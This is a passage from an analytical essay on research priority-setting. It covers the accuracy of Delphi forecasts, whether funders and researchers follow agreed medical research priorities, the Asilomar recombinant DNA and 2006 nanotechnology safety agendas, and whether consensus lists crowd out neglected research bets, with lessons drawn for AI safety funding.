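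Optimists tended to move their dates later, and people who had expected a technology after 2030 tended to move theirs earlier. If experts are usually too hopeful, the later medians may be more accurate. But a panellist who correctly expects an early breakthrough faces the same pressure as one who is merely enthusiastic, and the organisers cannot tell them apart at the time.

Respondents left 96 per cent of their judgements of importance unchanged after feedback, and Yokoo and Koshiba concluded that first-round answers would do just as well. This is a reason to doubt that a second round of scoring adds much to an exercise meant to set priorities. It also suggests that people feel less pressure to conform when they judge importance than when they guess a date, at least in an anonymous online survey with thousands of respondents.

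### Optimism in European panels

Britain's first Technology Foresight programme used a Delphi survey as part of its effort to set priorities. POST's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a report from Parliament's science office, describes fifteen panels, each covering a sector of the economy. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, checked the forecasts from three of these panels. Experts had expected about two thirds of the developments by 2004, but only a fraction had occurred by 2006.

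That is far below Japan's 70 per cent, but much of the gap comes from the scoring. Brandes checked the forecasts against their predicted dates and allowed only two years' grace, while the Japanese assessors allowed two decades or more and accepted partial success. Japan's figures for fully realised forecasts range from 10 to 28 per cent after twenty years. Many of the European experts' misses may have come true later.

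Brandes thought the most likely cause was strategic optimism, in which experts predict early success because it helps their field win support. Anonymity does not prevent this, because all panellists from a field have the same reason to make it look promising, and their answers can together shift the median.

Experts may also be sincerely too hopeful. Tichy (2004), in *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight*, analysed Austria's Technology Delphi and found that panellists who rated their own expertise higher were more optimistic. People who work on a technology know more about it, but they may pay more attention to progress in the laboratory than to the cost and delay of bringing it into use. Ambition and sincere hope are hard to separate in survey answers, and both make the forecast dates earlier.

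Dalkey's experiments had given more encouraging results for self-assessment. When students rated their own competence on each question, the combined ratings helped to identify which group answers were accurate. One plausible reason for the difference is that the students had no professional stake in the answers to factual questions, such as the number of telephones in Africa. Giving extra weight to self-declared experts may therefore improve factual estimates but worsen technology forecasts.

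Britain's second foresight programme dropped the Delphi survey. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) describes a shift from setting priorities towards encouraging people in general to think ahead, which depends much less on accurate dates.

### From forecasting to choosing research

A funder could not decide what to support from arrival dates alone, even if they were perfectly accurate. Suppose one technology will arrive in 2032 without extra money and in 2031 with it, while another will arrive in 2045 without it and in 2037 with it. A panel that correctly predicts 2032 and 2045 makes the first look like the better prospect, although the money would bring the first forward by one year and the second by eight. Helmer recognised that planners need conditional forecasts, which estimate what would follow from each choice open to them. The Japanese and British evaluations tested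 whether technologies arrived, so they cannot show whether the experts knew where extra money would have made the most difference.

In the AI safety survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents rated the tractability only of areas they felt they knew, and Tichy's results suggest that such people tend to be optimistic. If they were all equally optimistic, every area's score would be too high but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking becomes unreliable if people in some fields are more optimistic than people in others, or more practised at competing for grants.

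A panel can also be accurate about everything on its list and miss what matters most. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their method could not be expected to uncover unanticipated breakthroughs, because it extrapolated from existing knowledge. The Japanese experts did list animal cloning, so a funder who doubted their date of 2015 could still have supported the research. But if nobody proposes an idea in the first round, the panel gives no date for it, and later checks of the panel's forecasts will not count the omission as an error.

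## Whether funding and researchers follow agreed priorities

Agreed priorities can steer research only if people work on them. Medicine offers the most evidence on uptake, because organisers there have published hundreds of exercises and public databases record many of the later grants and trials. But most follow-up studies count research on the agreed topics without a comparison group.

### Grants that followed a conference

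The NIH, America's public funder of medical research, ran consensus conferences from 1977 to 2013 and published more than 160 statements from them, according to the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program*. The conferences were mainly meant to advise doctors and the public on disputed medical questions, but the statements also listed gaps for researchers to fill.

Portnoy, Miller and colleagues, in *Impact of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program*, checked whether NIH research followed six conferences held from 1998 to 2001. For each topic, they counted calls for proposals, notices and grants for projects that researchers had proposed themselves, and compared the three years before the conference with the three years after. In government databases, this activity rose for five topics and stayed level for the sixth. The team also asked staff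 at the sponsoring institutes which new initiatives they knew of that related to the conference. When the team counted only those initiatives, activity rose for two of the six topics.

The database count includes all research on the topic, whatever prompted it. The staff's answers come closer to counting only research that would not have happened without the statement, though they probably miss some cases, since an official may not know that an applicant had read it. Neither count has a comparison group. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, so research on most medical topics probably grew in those years, and the NIH may have held conferences on topics that were already attracting interest. A rise in five cases out of six is about what we might expect if the conferences had no effect.

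Since 2000, the American journal *Academic Emergency Medicine* has held a one-day conference each year to agree on a research agenda for a single topic, starting with medical errors. *Quantifying Federal Funding and Scholarly Output Related to the Academic Emergency Medicine Consensus Conferences* (Nishijima, Dinh and colleagues, 2014) reports that 137 (16 per cent) of the 852 people who wrote papers for the first eleven conferences later won federal money, for 318 projects worth $329 million in total. The median conference had 22 later projects on its topic, worth about $20 million. Other publications had cited each conference paper about 16 times on average.

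These grants are weak evidence of steering, because the journal invited papers from researchers who were already studying the topic, and such researchers are the most likely to win grants for it anyway. Nishijima and colleagues did not compare these researchers' funding with their funding before the conference, or with that of similar researchers who did not attend. They also did not check whether new grants went to people who had no part in writing the agenda, which we would expect if the agenda steered the field.

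Nishijima and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the conferences caused the later research. They also had a stake in the result. Five of the six authors held posts at the journal or on committees of the society that publishes it, and the society's board was asking whether the conferences were worth their cost of $60,000 to $100,000 each.

*Mapping the gap* (Holliman and Saunders, 2025) found that 60 of 246 emergency care papers from South Africa's Western Cape, or 24 per cent, addressed any of the 26 priorities that a local panel had agreed on. Five of the priorities had no papers at all. The priorities date from 2021 and the papers from 2017 to 2021, so the researchers had no list to follow. The low share suggests that the panel had identified real gaps. Measuring uptake would require repeating the count for later years.

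Holliman and Saunders also cite an earlier study in which 7 per cent of papers from two of the province's universities matched a national list from 2015. That is discouraging if the papers were published after the list, but without an earlier figure we can't tell whether the share had risen or fallen.

### What researchers do with a top ten

The James Lind Alliance tries to change what researchers study. Each of its partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians chooses ten research questions. In the final workshop, small groups rank the shortlisted questions separately, and the organisers combine their rankings. The participants then change groups and start the next round from the combined order.

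The resulting lists differ a good deal from what researchers were doing. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with samples of clinical trials that recruited patients in Britain. Drugs made up 18 per cent of the treatments in the priorities, 37 per cent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 per cent of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians therefore wanted research that the existing system was not supplying, so research that follows their lists is less likely to have happened anyway than research that follows a list of fashionable topics. The comparison doesn't test uptake either, because the trials and the lists come from roughly the same years.

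More than 100 partnerships had used the James Lind Alliance method by 2020, but Staley, Crowe and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many of the chosen topics had been funded. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), they interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Researchers tended to cite a partnership's top ten priorities to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. Some said it gave them the confidence to keep applying. Nobody reported that a researcher had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it was not on the list.

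The sample is small, and only three interviewees were researchers who had worked with a list they hadn't helped write. But most of the others had led or taken part in a partnership, and would have had good reason to mention a researcher who changed course because of the partnership.

A priority list can still change which research happens without changing what researchers propose. If two teams apply for one grant, the funder can choose the team whose topic is on the list. Several charities use the lists this way, as one criterion among others. Some of the interviewees warned that applicants may present a project they already wanted to do as fitting a broadly worded priority. An evaluator who counts grants on priority topics would then record high uptake when only the wording of the applications had changed.

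### CHNRI scores and the funders

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method is meant to give funders more detail than a top ten. The organisers fix the region, the diseases and the time frame, which is usually ten years. Experts score each research idea by answering yes or no on a set of criteria (five in the standard version). They can leave an answer blank if they don't know enough. An idea's score on each criterion is the percentage of yes answers, and its overall score is the average across the criteria.

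Suppose ten experts score two invented ideas:

| Criterion | Train health workers to give an existing treatment | Develop a new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers could answer the question | 90% | 60% |
| The result would be effective | 80% | 50% |
| Health services could deliver and afford it | 80% | 40% |
| It could greatly reduce the burden of disease | 60% | 90% |
| It would reduce inequality | 90% | 60% |
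| **Overall score** | **80%** | **60%** |

On the drug's effectiveness, two experts left the answer blank and four of the other eight said yes, which gives 50 per cent. A funder who cares mainly about the burden of disease can give that criterion extra weight, but the drug would come out ahead only if that criterion counted more than four times as much as each of the others.

Priority lists often favour research on getting effective care to more people. *Newborn health research priorities beyond 2015* (2014) reports an exercise run for the World Health Organization (WHO), in which the top ten ideas scored between 79 and 90 per cent. Nine of them were about getting effective care to more mothers and babies.

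*Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) describes how the WHO tried to find out whether funders would pay for priorities like these. In March 2009, it invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to Geneva, and 16 took part, anonymously and without committing their employers. For each of five major causes of child death, they divided an imaginary $100 among the ten top priorities according to what their organisations would be likely to fund. An even split would have given each priority $10. The averages ran from $2.50 to $20.10, and only 4 of the 50 priorities clearly stood out. One of these concerned the barriers to using oral rehydration therapy, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea.

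This shows that the experts' criteria left out much of what funders cared about. The participants also wanted ideas that were novel, specific, good value for money and compatible with their earlier investments. The funders didn't necessarily reject the other 46, because giving more to some items from a fixed sum meant giving less to others. Rudan and colleagues concluded that organisers should involve funders early, or the results might have very little influence on what they fund.

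*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports that the Gates Foundation gave grants to Igor Rudan, who had led the method's development, to adapt it to new technologies against childhood pneumonia, diarrhoea and infections in newborns. The foundation was paying for advice on questions that already interested it, rather than adopting a finished list of priorities.

The newborn exercise had the most favourable follow-up results. Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, searched publications, trial registries and funders' websites for research on 20 of the exercise's priorities up to May 2022. Uptake was high for eight priorities and moderate for eleven, by criteria they had set beforehand. They found no adequate research on whether training community health workers to treat newborn sepsis at home is effective, the one remaining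 priority.

The figure of nineteen out of twenty may overstate the exercise's influence, because researchers may already have been working on many of these questions. In *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, the organisers acknowledge that the highest scores may favour familiar questions and research in progress. Only about one in six of the people they invited completed the scoring. In a doctoral thesis on the method, Yoshida (2019) also found substantial potential for self-selection in earlier CHNRI exercises. If the experts who reply are the most active in the field, they may rank their own current projects highly and then carry them out.

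Gupta and colleagues could have tested this by also searching for research on questions that had scored poorly. If those questions had been studied nearly as much as the high-scoring ones, the list would have made little difference.

*Two decades of the CHNRI method* dates the first evaluation of the method's impact to 2024–2025, which is late for a method with more than 200 published exercises by 2025. The WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office may have a more useful approach. It has set priorities for Jordan and Pakistan and plans to compare later research funding with a baseline. The comparison would show whether funding changed, but finding the cause would also require comparison topics.

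### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Even when a funder turns a priority into a call for proposals, scientists have to choose to apply. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get them to do so. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for topics it specifies, and scientists can apply for it or keep submitting their own ideas to the open competitions. Agency staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps where the NIH has no active grants. Many of these topics are therefore ones that scientists had not been choosing on their own, so the calls are a fair stand-in for a list of neglected priorities.

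Myers used software to compare the text of each call with the scientists' earlier publications. Two documents count as similar if they share many terms, and rare terms carry more weight. He then modelled the decision to apply as a trade-off between the funding a scientist can expect to win, which depends partly on how many others apply, and the drawbacks of moving away from familiar work.

The cost was high. Myers calculated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the summary of an early version reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A standard deviation is a typical difference in how far scientists' new proposals lie from their past work, and it is not a large move. In Myers's example, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would move about that far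 by switching their next project from a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys to a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

The two figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. A funder with $4 million a year could support twelve scientists at that rate, but only three if it had to pay each enough to move by one standard deviation. The fourfold increase is in expected funding, so a funder might achieve part of it by improving applicants' chances of winning instead of offering larger grants.

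Scientists' existing work predicts whether they will apply for funding much better than the size of the fund does. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work is closest to a call has roughly 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile. This is partly because changing direction can mean giving up specialised knowledge and equipment, and a single piece of laboratory apparatus often costs more than $100,000. Students have less of either to give up, and so might researchers in fields that need little equipment, including parts of AI safety. Myers's figures come from established biomedical scientists, so they may overstate how hard it is for both groups to change direction.

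Targeted calls can still be worth the money. In the early version of his study, Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. In the published version, he suggests that the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for targeted grants. A funder can therefore get good work from a call even if most of it comes from researchers already close to the topic.

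Evidence from Sweden makes it harder to tell how much funding itself changes what researchers study. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) studied targeted funding calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. After a call, applicants' work moved closer to its topic, relative to the work of comparable scientists who had not applied. But rejected applicants' work moved as much as that of the winners. Perhaps planning a project changed their direction, in which case a call influences more people than it funds. Or perhaps they applied because they were already moving towards the topic, and the call changed little. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which explanation is right.

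### What uptake depends on

Whether a funder commits to the list in advance seems to matter most. Staley and colleagues interviewed leaders of partnerships at charities that also fund research, and one said the charity's board now expected reports on progress against the ten priorities. Another charity, Parkinson's UK, put out a joint call on incontinence with others whose lists also included it. But partnership leaders found that inviting outside funders to meetings was not enough to influence the funders' decisions.

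An older comparison of British trials, described by Crowe and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Chalmers and others examined trials that the main non-commercial funders had supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the medical charities mostly responded to researchers' own proposals, and their trials were mainly of drugs and mainly for cancer and heart disease. Government health departments more often chose the questions before asking for proposals, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and illness. The funders' different missions may explain part of this, but waiting for applications seems unlikely to have produced the same range.

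Somebody also has to keep working on the list after the organisers publish it. One person led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. The Eczema Society could promote the eczema list, but cellulitis had no such organisation, and that partnership lost momentum. Follow-up also includes turning broad topics into questions that a study can answer. One funder wrote a call for proposals on a priority without consulting the partnership behind it, and worded the call so badly that nobody could write one.

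Agreed priorities also need researchers who are able and willing to work on them, as Myers's results would suggest. Some themed calls drew a poor response because too few people had the skills or the interest. The MS Society, a British charity for people with multiple sclerosis, dealt with this by working with research groups to plan a clinical trial, which an American charity then funded. The Lyme disease partnership, however, could not persuade any clinical researchers to join its steering group, and seven years later nobody in Britain had studied its priorities.

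Funding may also have to be long-term to keep researchers on a priority topic. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British scientists, some with grants on themes the funder had chosen and some with grants for their own ideas. Those with themed grants changed their topics more, but both groups tended to drift back towards their original interests when the grants ended. A short grant may answer one question on a list, but it is unlikely to build a lasting group of researchers around a neglected topic.

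When a funder commits early to a consensus exercise, the agreed priorities are more likely to be funded, but the exercise may not have changed the funder's decisions. A funder that helps to shape the advice may already have been leaning towards the same decision, as with the Lighthill report. The James Lind Alliance's asthma partnership is a more convincing case of an exercise influencing funding. According to Stephen Holgate, who chaired the UK Respiratory Research Collaborative, nobody would have discovered how much support there was for research on breathing exercises if the partnership had not brought patients and researchers together. A trial of breathing exercises then received funding.

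## Safety agendas agreed for recombinant DNA and nanotechnology

In the 1970s, molecular biologists had to choose safety research for a technology that was only a few years old, whereas the medical panels chose research on diseases that doctors already knew well. The biologists had learned to cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another, and grow the combination, called recombinant DNA, in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some feared creating bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics, which laboratory workers might carry out of the lab. In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume.

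### What the Asilomar scientists asked for

The participants at Asilomar agreed that most experiments should go ahead, with stronger precautions for those that seemed riskier. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) describes four levels of containment. They ranged from the lowest, where researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench, to the highest, where they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the lowest level. Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria generally needed the third level and a weakened host. Nobody was to clone toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs for the time being.

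The organisers admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they also asked for research. They wanted biologists to build bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory. Vectors are the viruses or small loops of DNA that carry foreign genes into a bacterium. The organisers also gave high priority to measuring the risk. Nobody knew how long laboratory strains survived in nature, whether foreign DNA helped them to survive, or whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. The organisers warned that molecular biologists did not usually do such experiments and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

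The NIH backed this agenda from the start. One of its advisory committees met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules, and the agency issued full guidelines in 1976. The NIH was the main funder of this research and had the scientific standing to set laboratory rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Researchers who ignored the guidelines could lose their grants.

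### Building a weaker bacterium

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, led the best-known attempt to build a weakened host. He started with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and already survived poorly in the human gut. His team disabled its ability to make a cell-wall component that is scarce in the gut, so that the bacteria should burst unless researchers supplied it. Some survived by coating themselves in a sticky sugar, so the team disabled their ability to make the sugar too. They also made the strain sensitive to bile.

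The NIH approved Curtiss's strain, χ1776, in late 1976. To qualify, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going under test conditions in which the strain was supposed to die. The organisers had expected safer strains "in the near future", and Curtiss needed nearly two years to produce one.

The weakened hosts turned out to be less safe than they had seemed, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. So biologists did the research that the conference asked for, but it gave less protection than they expected.

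Some of this work would have happened without the conference, since experiments on safer strains were already under way when it began. But the rules gave other researchers a strong reason to want the results. Anyone who hoped to put mammalian DNA into bacteria needed an approved host, so safety work became the quickest way to resume those experiments.

### Measuring the risk and relaxing the rules

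To measure the danger, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, simulated the feared accident. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. If the bacteria could release working virus inside an animal, the mice would become infected. The mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA caused infection when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a scientists' association, planned a similar test.

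The safety rules slowed the experiment meant to check them. Rowe and Martin needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment, and they did not publish their results until 1979. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes in his memoir that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

By then the NIH had already begun to relax its rules, largely because specialists had reassessed what they already knew. Experts on infection met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. Two British scientists had presented evidence for the same conclusion at Asilomar. Virologists met at Ascot, England, in 1978, and the NIH used their recommendations in its revised rules that December, according to Cassata and de Chadarevian's *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025). The burden of proof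 was shifting from those who wanted to do an experiment to those who wanted to restrict it.

Basic research that nobody had put on the safety agenda also helped. In 1977, biologists discovered that animal genes are usually interrupted by stretches of DNA that bacteria can't edit out. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore unlikely to make a working protein, harmful or otherwise, inside *E. coli*.

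The rules loosened rapidly in the early 1980s. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the conference and the committee together delayed the field by two or three years at most. He attributes much of the trouble between 1976 and 1978 to the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines. Another drawback was that a new European laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-risk containment facility that soon became obsolete. But Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there.

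The historian Luis Campos told the 2025 anniversary meeting that Asilomar is remembered in three competing ways, as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist gathering, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, hold the first view, although they consider the original fears "greatly overstated". These opinions are compatible, because the scientists at Asilomar didn't have to think disaster likely to prepare for it, and learning that a danger is small is useful because it lets people drop expensive precautions.

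It is much harder to say whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of escape. These precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. We can learn little from the harmless outcome about which of these the Asilomar rules would have achieved.

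### What the organisers left off the agenda

The conference dealt only with accidents. David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, opened it by calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, one working group wanted a treaty to ban genetically altered microbes for military use. In the final session, some participants tried repeatedly to add a statement that nobody should ever do certain experiments. Berg offered a compromise that ruled out some experiments with the containment then available but left open whether they might be acceptable later.

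The omitted danger was real. The Soviet Union had started a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA before the conference met.

Baltimore's defence was that the participants disagreed about whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry. The organisers had less than four days to reach an agreement, and biologists could at least discuss evidence about accidents. Even then, several eminent scientists voted against the final statement. Grace reports that a similar process for stem-cell research apparently failed because the disputes were not scientific. That is only one case, but it supports the view that a wider agenda could have prevented any agreement in 1975.

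This explains why one meeting had to be narrow, though the organisers could have named misuse as a problem for another meeting. Baltimore discussed misuse afterwards with American arms control officials. In 1980, members of the Biological Weapons Convention confirmed that the treaty covered recombinant DNA, but the Soviet programme went ahead anyway.

The choice of participants also narrowed the agenda. Berg largely chose them, and most were scientists who wanted to use the technique. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about the work ahead, although they were meeting because of concern about its dangers. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy researcher, argues in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* that the conference reinforced the idea that "physical risks should be the primary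 concern". Many later disputes, especially in poorer countries, concerned patents and farmers' interests.

When scientists and others returned to Asilomar in 2025, the organisers made pathogen research and biological weapons one of five themes, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

### Five challenges for nanotechnology

Nanotechnologists make materials with structures billionths of a metre across, a scale at which familiar substances can behave unusually. By 2006, manufacturers claimed to be selling more than 300 such products. Toxicologists had reason to worry, because the harm from inhaled dust depends on its size and shape as well as its chemistry. Long, thin asbestos fibres cause lung disease, for example, but grinding them shorter makes them much less harmful.

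That year the physicist Andrew Maynard and 13 co-authors published *Safe handling of nanotechnology* in the journal *Nature*, setting out five "grand challenges" for safety research. They gave each challenge a deadline, often with separate deadlines for its parts. They conceded that they could not set the international research agenda on their own.

Ten years later, Maynard and co-author Robert Aitken reviewed the results. The table shows the original deadlines and what *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures* (Warheit, 2018) reports about that review.

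| Challenge | Deadline set in 2006 | Progress by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments to measure exposure | Cheap personal air sampler by 2009; water monitors by 2011; sensors that also indicate possible harm by 2016 | Little |
| Methods to test toxicity | Agreed screening tests by 2008, validated by 2011; study of fibre-shaped particles by 2011; alternatives to animal tests by 2021 | Progress, judged partly by the number of publications |
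| Models to predict effects on people and the environment, and to design safer materials | 2016 | Little |
| Ways to assess a product's effects from manufacture to disposal | 2011 | Progress, judged partly by the number of publications |
| Strategic research programmes | 2007 | Appreciable progress, including an American research plan, European funding and international work on standard tests |

Maynard and Aitken were assessing an agenda they had helped to write, in a field where they worked. *'Safe handling of nanotechnology' ten years on* (2016), published by the Institute of Occupational Medicine, which Aitken ran, calls their review a "personal assessment". They had little reason to invent failures, so the critical shortfalls they reported are more believable than the successes.

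Other evidence suggests the successes were smaller than they look. The strategic programmes were due within a year, but in 2009 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, were still calling for a national strategy. Maynard himself complained in *Ensuring success through safety*, published in Public Service Review, that there had been "substantially more talk than action". A later committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that toxicity studies often used far higher doses than people would encounter and looked only for short-term effects.

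The number of publications is a particularly poor guide. Warheit describes a review by Krug, who was not among the 2006 authors, of more than 10,000 papers on nanomaterial safety. Many, perhaps most, did not describe the tested particles well enough for the findings to be reliable. Researchers had plainly taken up the subject, but regulators could not use much of their work to determine which materials were safe.

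Research on the narrowest question went better. In 2008, well ahead of the 2011 deadline, a team that included four of the 2006 authors reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into the abdomens of mice. The finding gave manufacturers and regulators a specific reason to treat long fibres with caution. However, those four had helped write the agenda, so they might have run the experiment even without it.

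### Why the biologists got answers sooner

Both groups set some goals specific enough to check. The biologists called for a host bacterium with no more than one survivor in 100 million, and the nanotechnology group called for a cheap air sampler by 2009. Specific goals therefore don't explain why the biologists delivered more.

The stronger explanation is that the NIH turned the Asilomar agenda into conditions for doing research. Biologists needed weakened hosts to go ahead with their experiments, whereas companies could sell nanomaterials without waiting for better air samplers. Governments paid for nanotechnology safety research, but the scientists who proposed the 2006 agenda could not direct the money to the instruments and models they considered missing.

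The biologists could also correct their agenda sooner because they were studying one well-known bacterium and could test its survival in days or weeks. Nanotechnology covers a vast number of materials that differ in size, shape, coating and chemistry. Warheit puts the cost of a single long-term inhalation study at about $2 million, and a lifetime study in rats takes two years. Even so, the NIH took until the end of 1978 to make the first major revision of its rules, which suggests that quick experiments aren't enough unless somebody also has the job of changing the rules.

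AI safety researchers can't assume they will get such quick answers. Grace found that the biggest difference between Asilomar and AI safety work in 2015 was that Asilomar dealt with experiments scientists could already do, whereas AI researchers were preparing for dangers 15 or more years away. The gap has since narrowed because researchers can now test capable AI systems directly, but it remains for dangers that only future systems would pose.

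Maynard and Aitken concluded that their goals were "as relevant today" as they had been ten years earlier, if one replaced "engineered nanomaterials" with the broader term "environmental agents". Instruments and predictive models did remain gaps, which could show foresight, but an unmet goal can also stay relevant because it was too hard or because nobody funded it. Once the goals apply to almost any substance in the environment, they no longer help a funder choose between projects.

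The nanotechnology agenda's original deadlines were more useful because they could show its authors to be wrong. Much of the Asilomar agenda had lost its urgency within about seven years because biologists had learned that the danger was small, so going out of date can be a sign that a safety agenda succeeded.

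## The argument that consensus crowds out neglected bets

Even a list of good priorities can do harm if it draws money and people away from something better. The work most at risk consists of *neglected bets*, lines of research that get few resources and whose chance of success most experts rate low or have never assessed. The argument that consensus exercises crowd out these bets rests on four premises:

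1. Averaging experts' scores favours work that nobody dislikes over work that a few experts think excellent.
2. Money and people follow the resulting list.
3. What the listed work gains comes out of other work instead of adding to the total.
4. The work that loses would have got more out of its next unit of money or time than the listed work does.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 24 per cent.

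### Why unusual ideas score badly

Suppose ten experts all value a safe research idea at 20 units. Three of them value a bold idea at 100, and the other seven think it worthless. The bold idea's average value is 30, so it should win. But experts in consensus exercises rarely give values in this form. On a five-point scale, the bold idea might get three 5s and seven 1s, an average of 2.2, while the safe one gets ten 3s. The safe idea then wins, more because the three enthusiasts can't score the bold idea above 5 than because the scores are averaged.

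Other formats can put neglected bets at a greater disadvantage. Yes-or-no questions don't let experts show how strongly they feel. One determined objector may be able to get a sentence dropped from a consensus statement.

But the seven sceptics may well be right. Many ideas that most experts dismiss are bad, and organisers average scores partly to stop a few enthusiasts from getting their way. The enthusiasts may also be the people who work on the idea, and in Austria's technology survey the panellists who rated their own expertise higher were more optimistic. So the premise can be true without making the lists worse. Whether the lists are worse depends on how often the minority is right and on whether experts mark work down merely for being unusual. Researchers have studied the latter mainly in grant review.

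### Whether anything moves, and from where

A consensus list can crowd out neglected bets only if researchers follow it, and they may not. In medicine, researchers mostly cited the James Lind Alliance's top-ten lists to support studies they already planned, and Myers found that established scientists need a lot of extra money to change topic even modestly. But this is a weak defense of consensus exercises, because a list that doesn't change what researchers study does no good either.

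The premise is more plausible where a funder makes following the list a condition of funding, as the NIH did after Asilomar. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that how scientists spread themselves across rival methods depends on institutions as well as individual choices. If so, the same list could have a large effect in a field with one dominant funder but almost none in a field with fifty funders.

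Listed topics can grow without other work shrinking. Suppose a field has $10 million, of which $1 million goes to a neglected line. If funders move half of that $1 million to a listed topic, the neglected line loses $500,000. If a new funder instead responds to the list by adding $4 million to the listed topics, the neglected line's share falls from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, but it still has its $1 million. A falling share alone therefore doesn't show crowding out.

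Researchers are harder to add than money, so the new funder might hire away those working on the neglected line, leaving that line with a budget but no staff. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, assumed a fixed number of scientists in his models. He called this assumption unreasonable, but added that the difficulty of retraining may slow movement between fields. Crowding out is therefore more likely in the first few years after an exercise, when trained people are scarce, than over a decade, when universities can train more.

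Popular work that happened to miss the list may also lose support. A research direction with two researchers has little to lose, so the bigger danger for a neglected bet is probably that it never grows, which funding records would not show as a loss.

### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, asked when a field should put some of its people on a method that everyone considers inferior. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They all agreed that X-ray crystallography gave any one of them a better chance than guessing and building models, so they all used it. "They are still working on the problem", he wrote. Each chemist had chosen sensibly, but nobody had tried the other method.

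A worked example shows what they may have lost. Suppose method A has a 0.6(1 − e^(−n/5)) chance of success when *n* researchers work on it. This chance rises towards 0.6 as researchers join, with each one adding less than the one before. Method B has the same formula with 0.3 in place of 0.6, and the two methods succeed or fail independently. The field has 20 researchers and needs only one of the methods to work.

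| Researchers on A and B | B's ceiling | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

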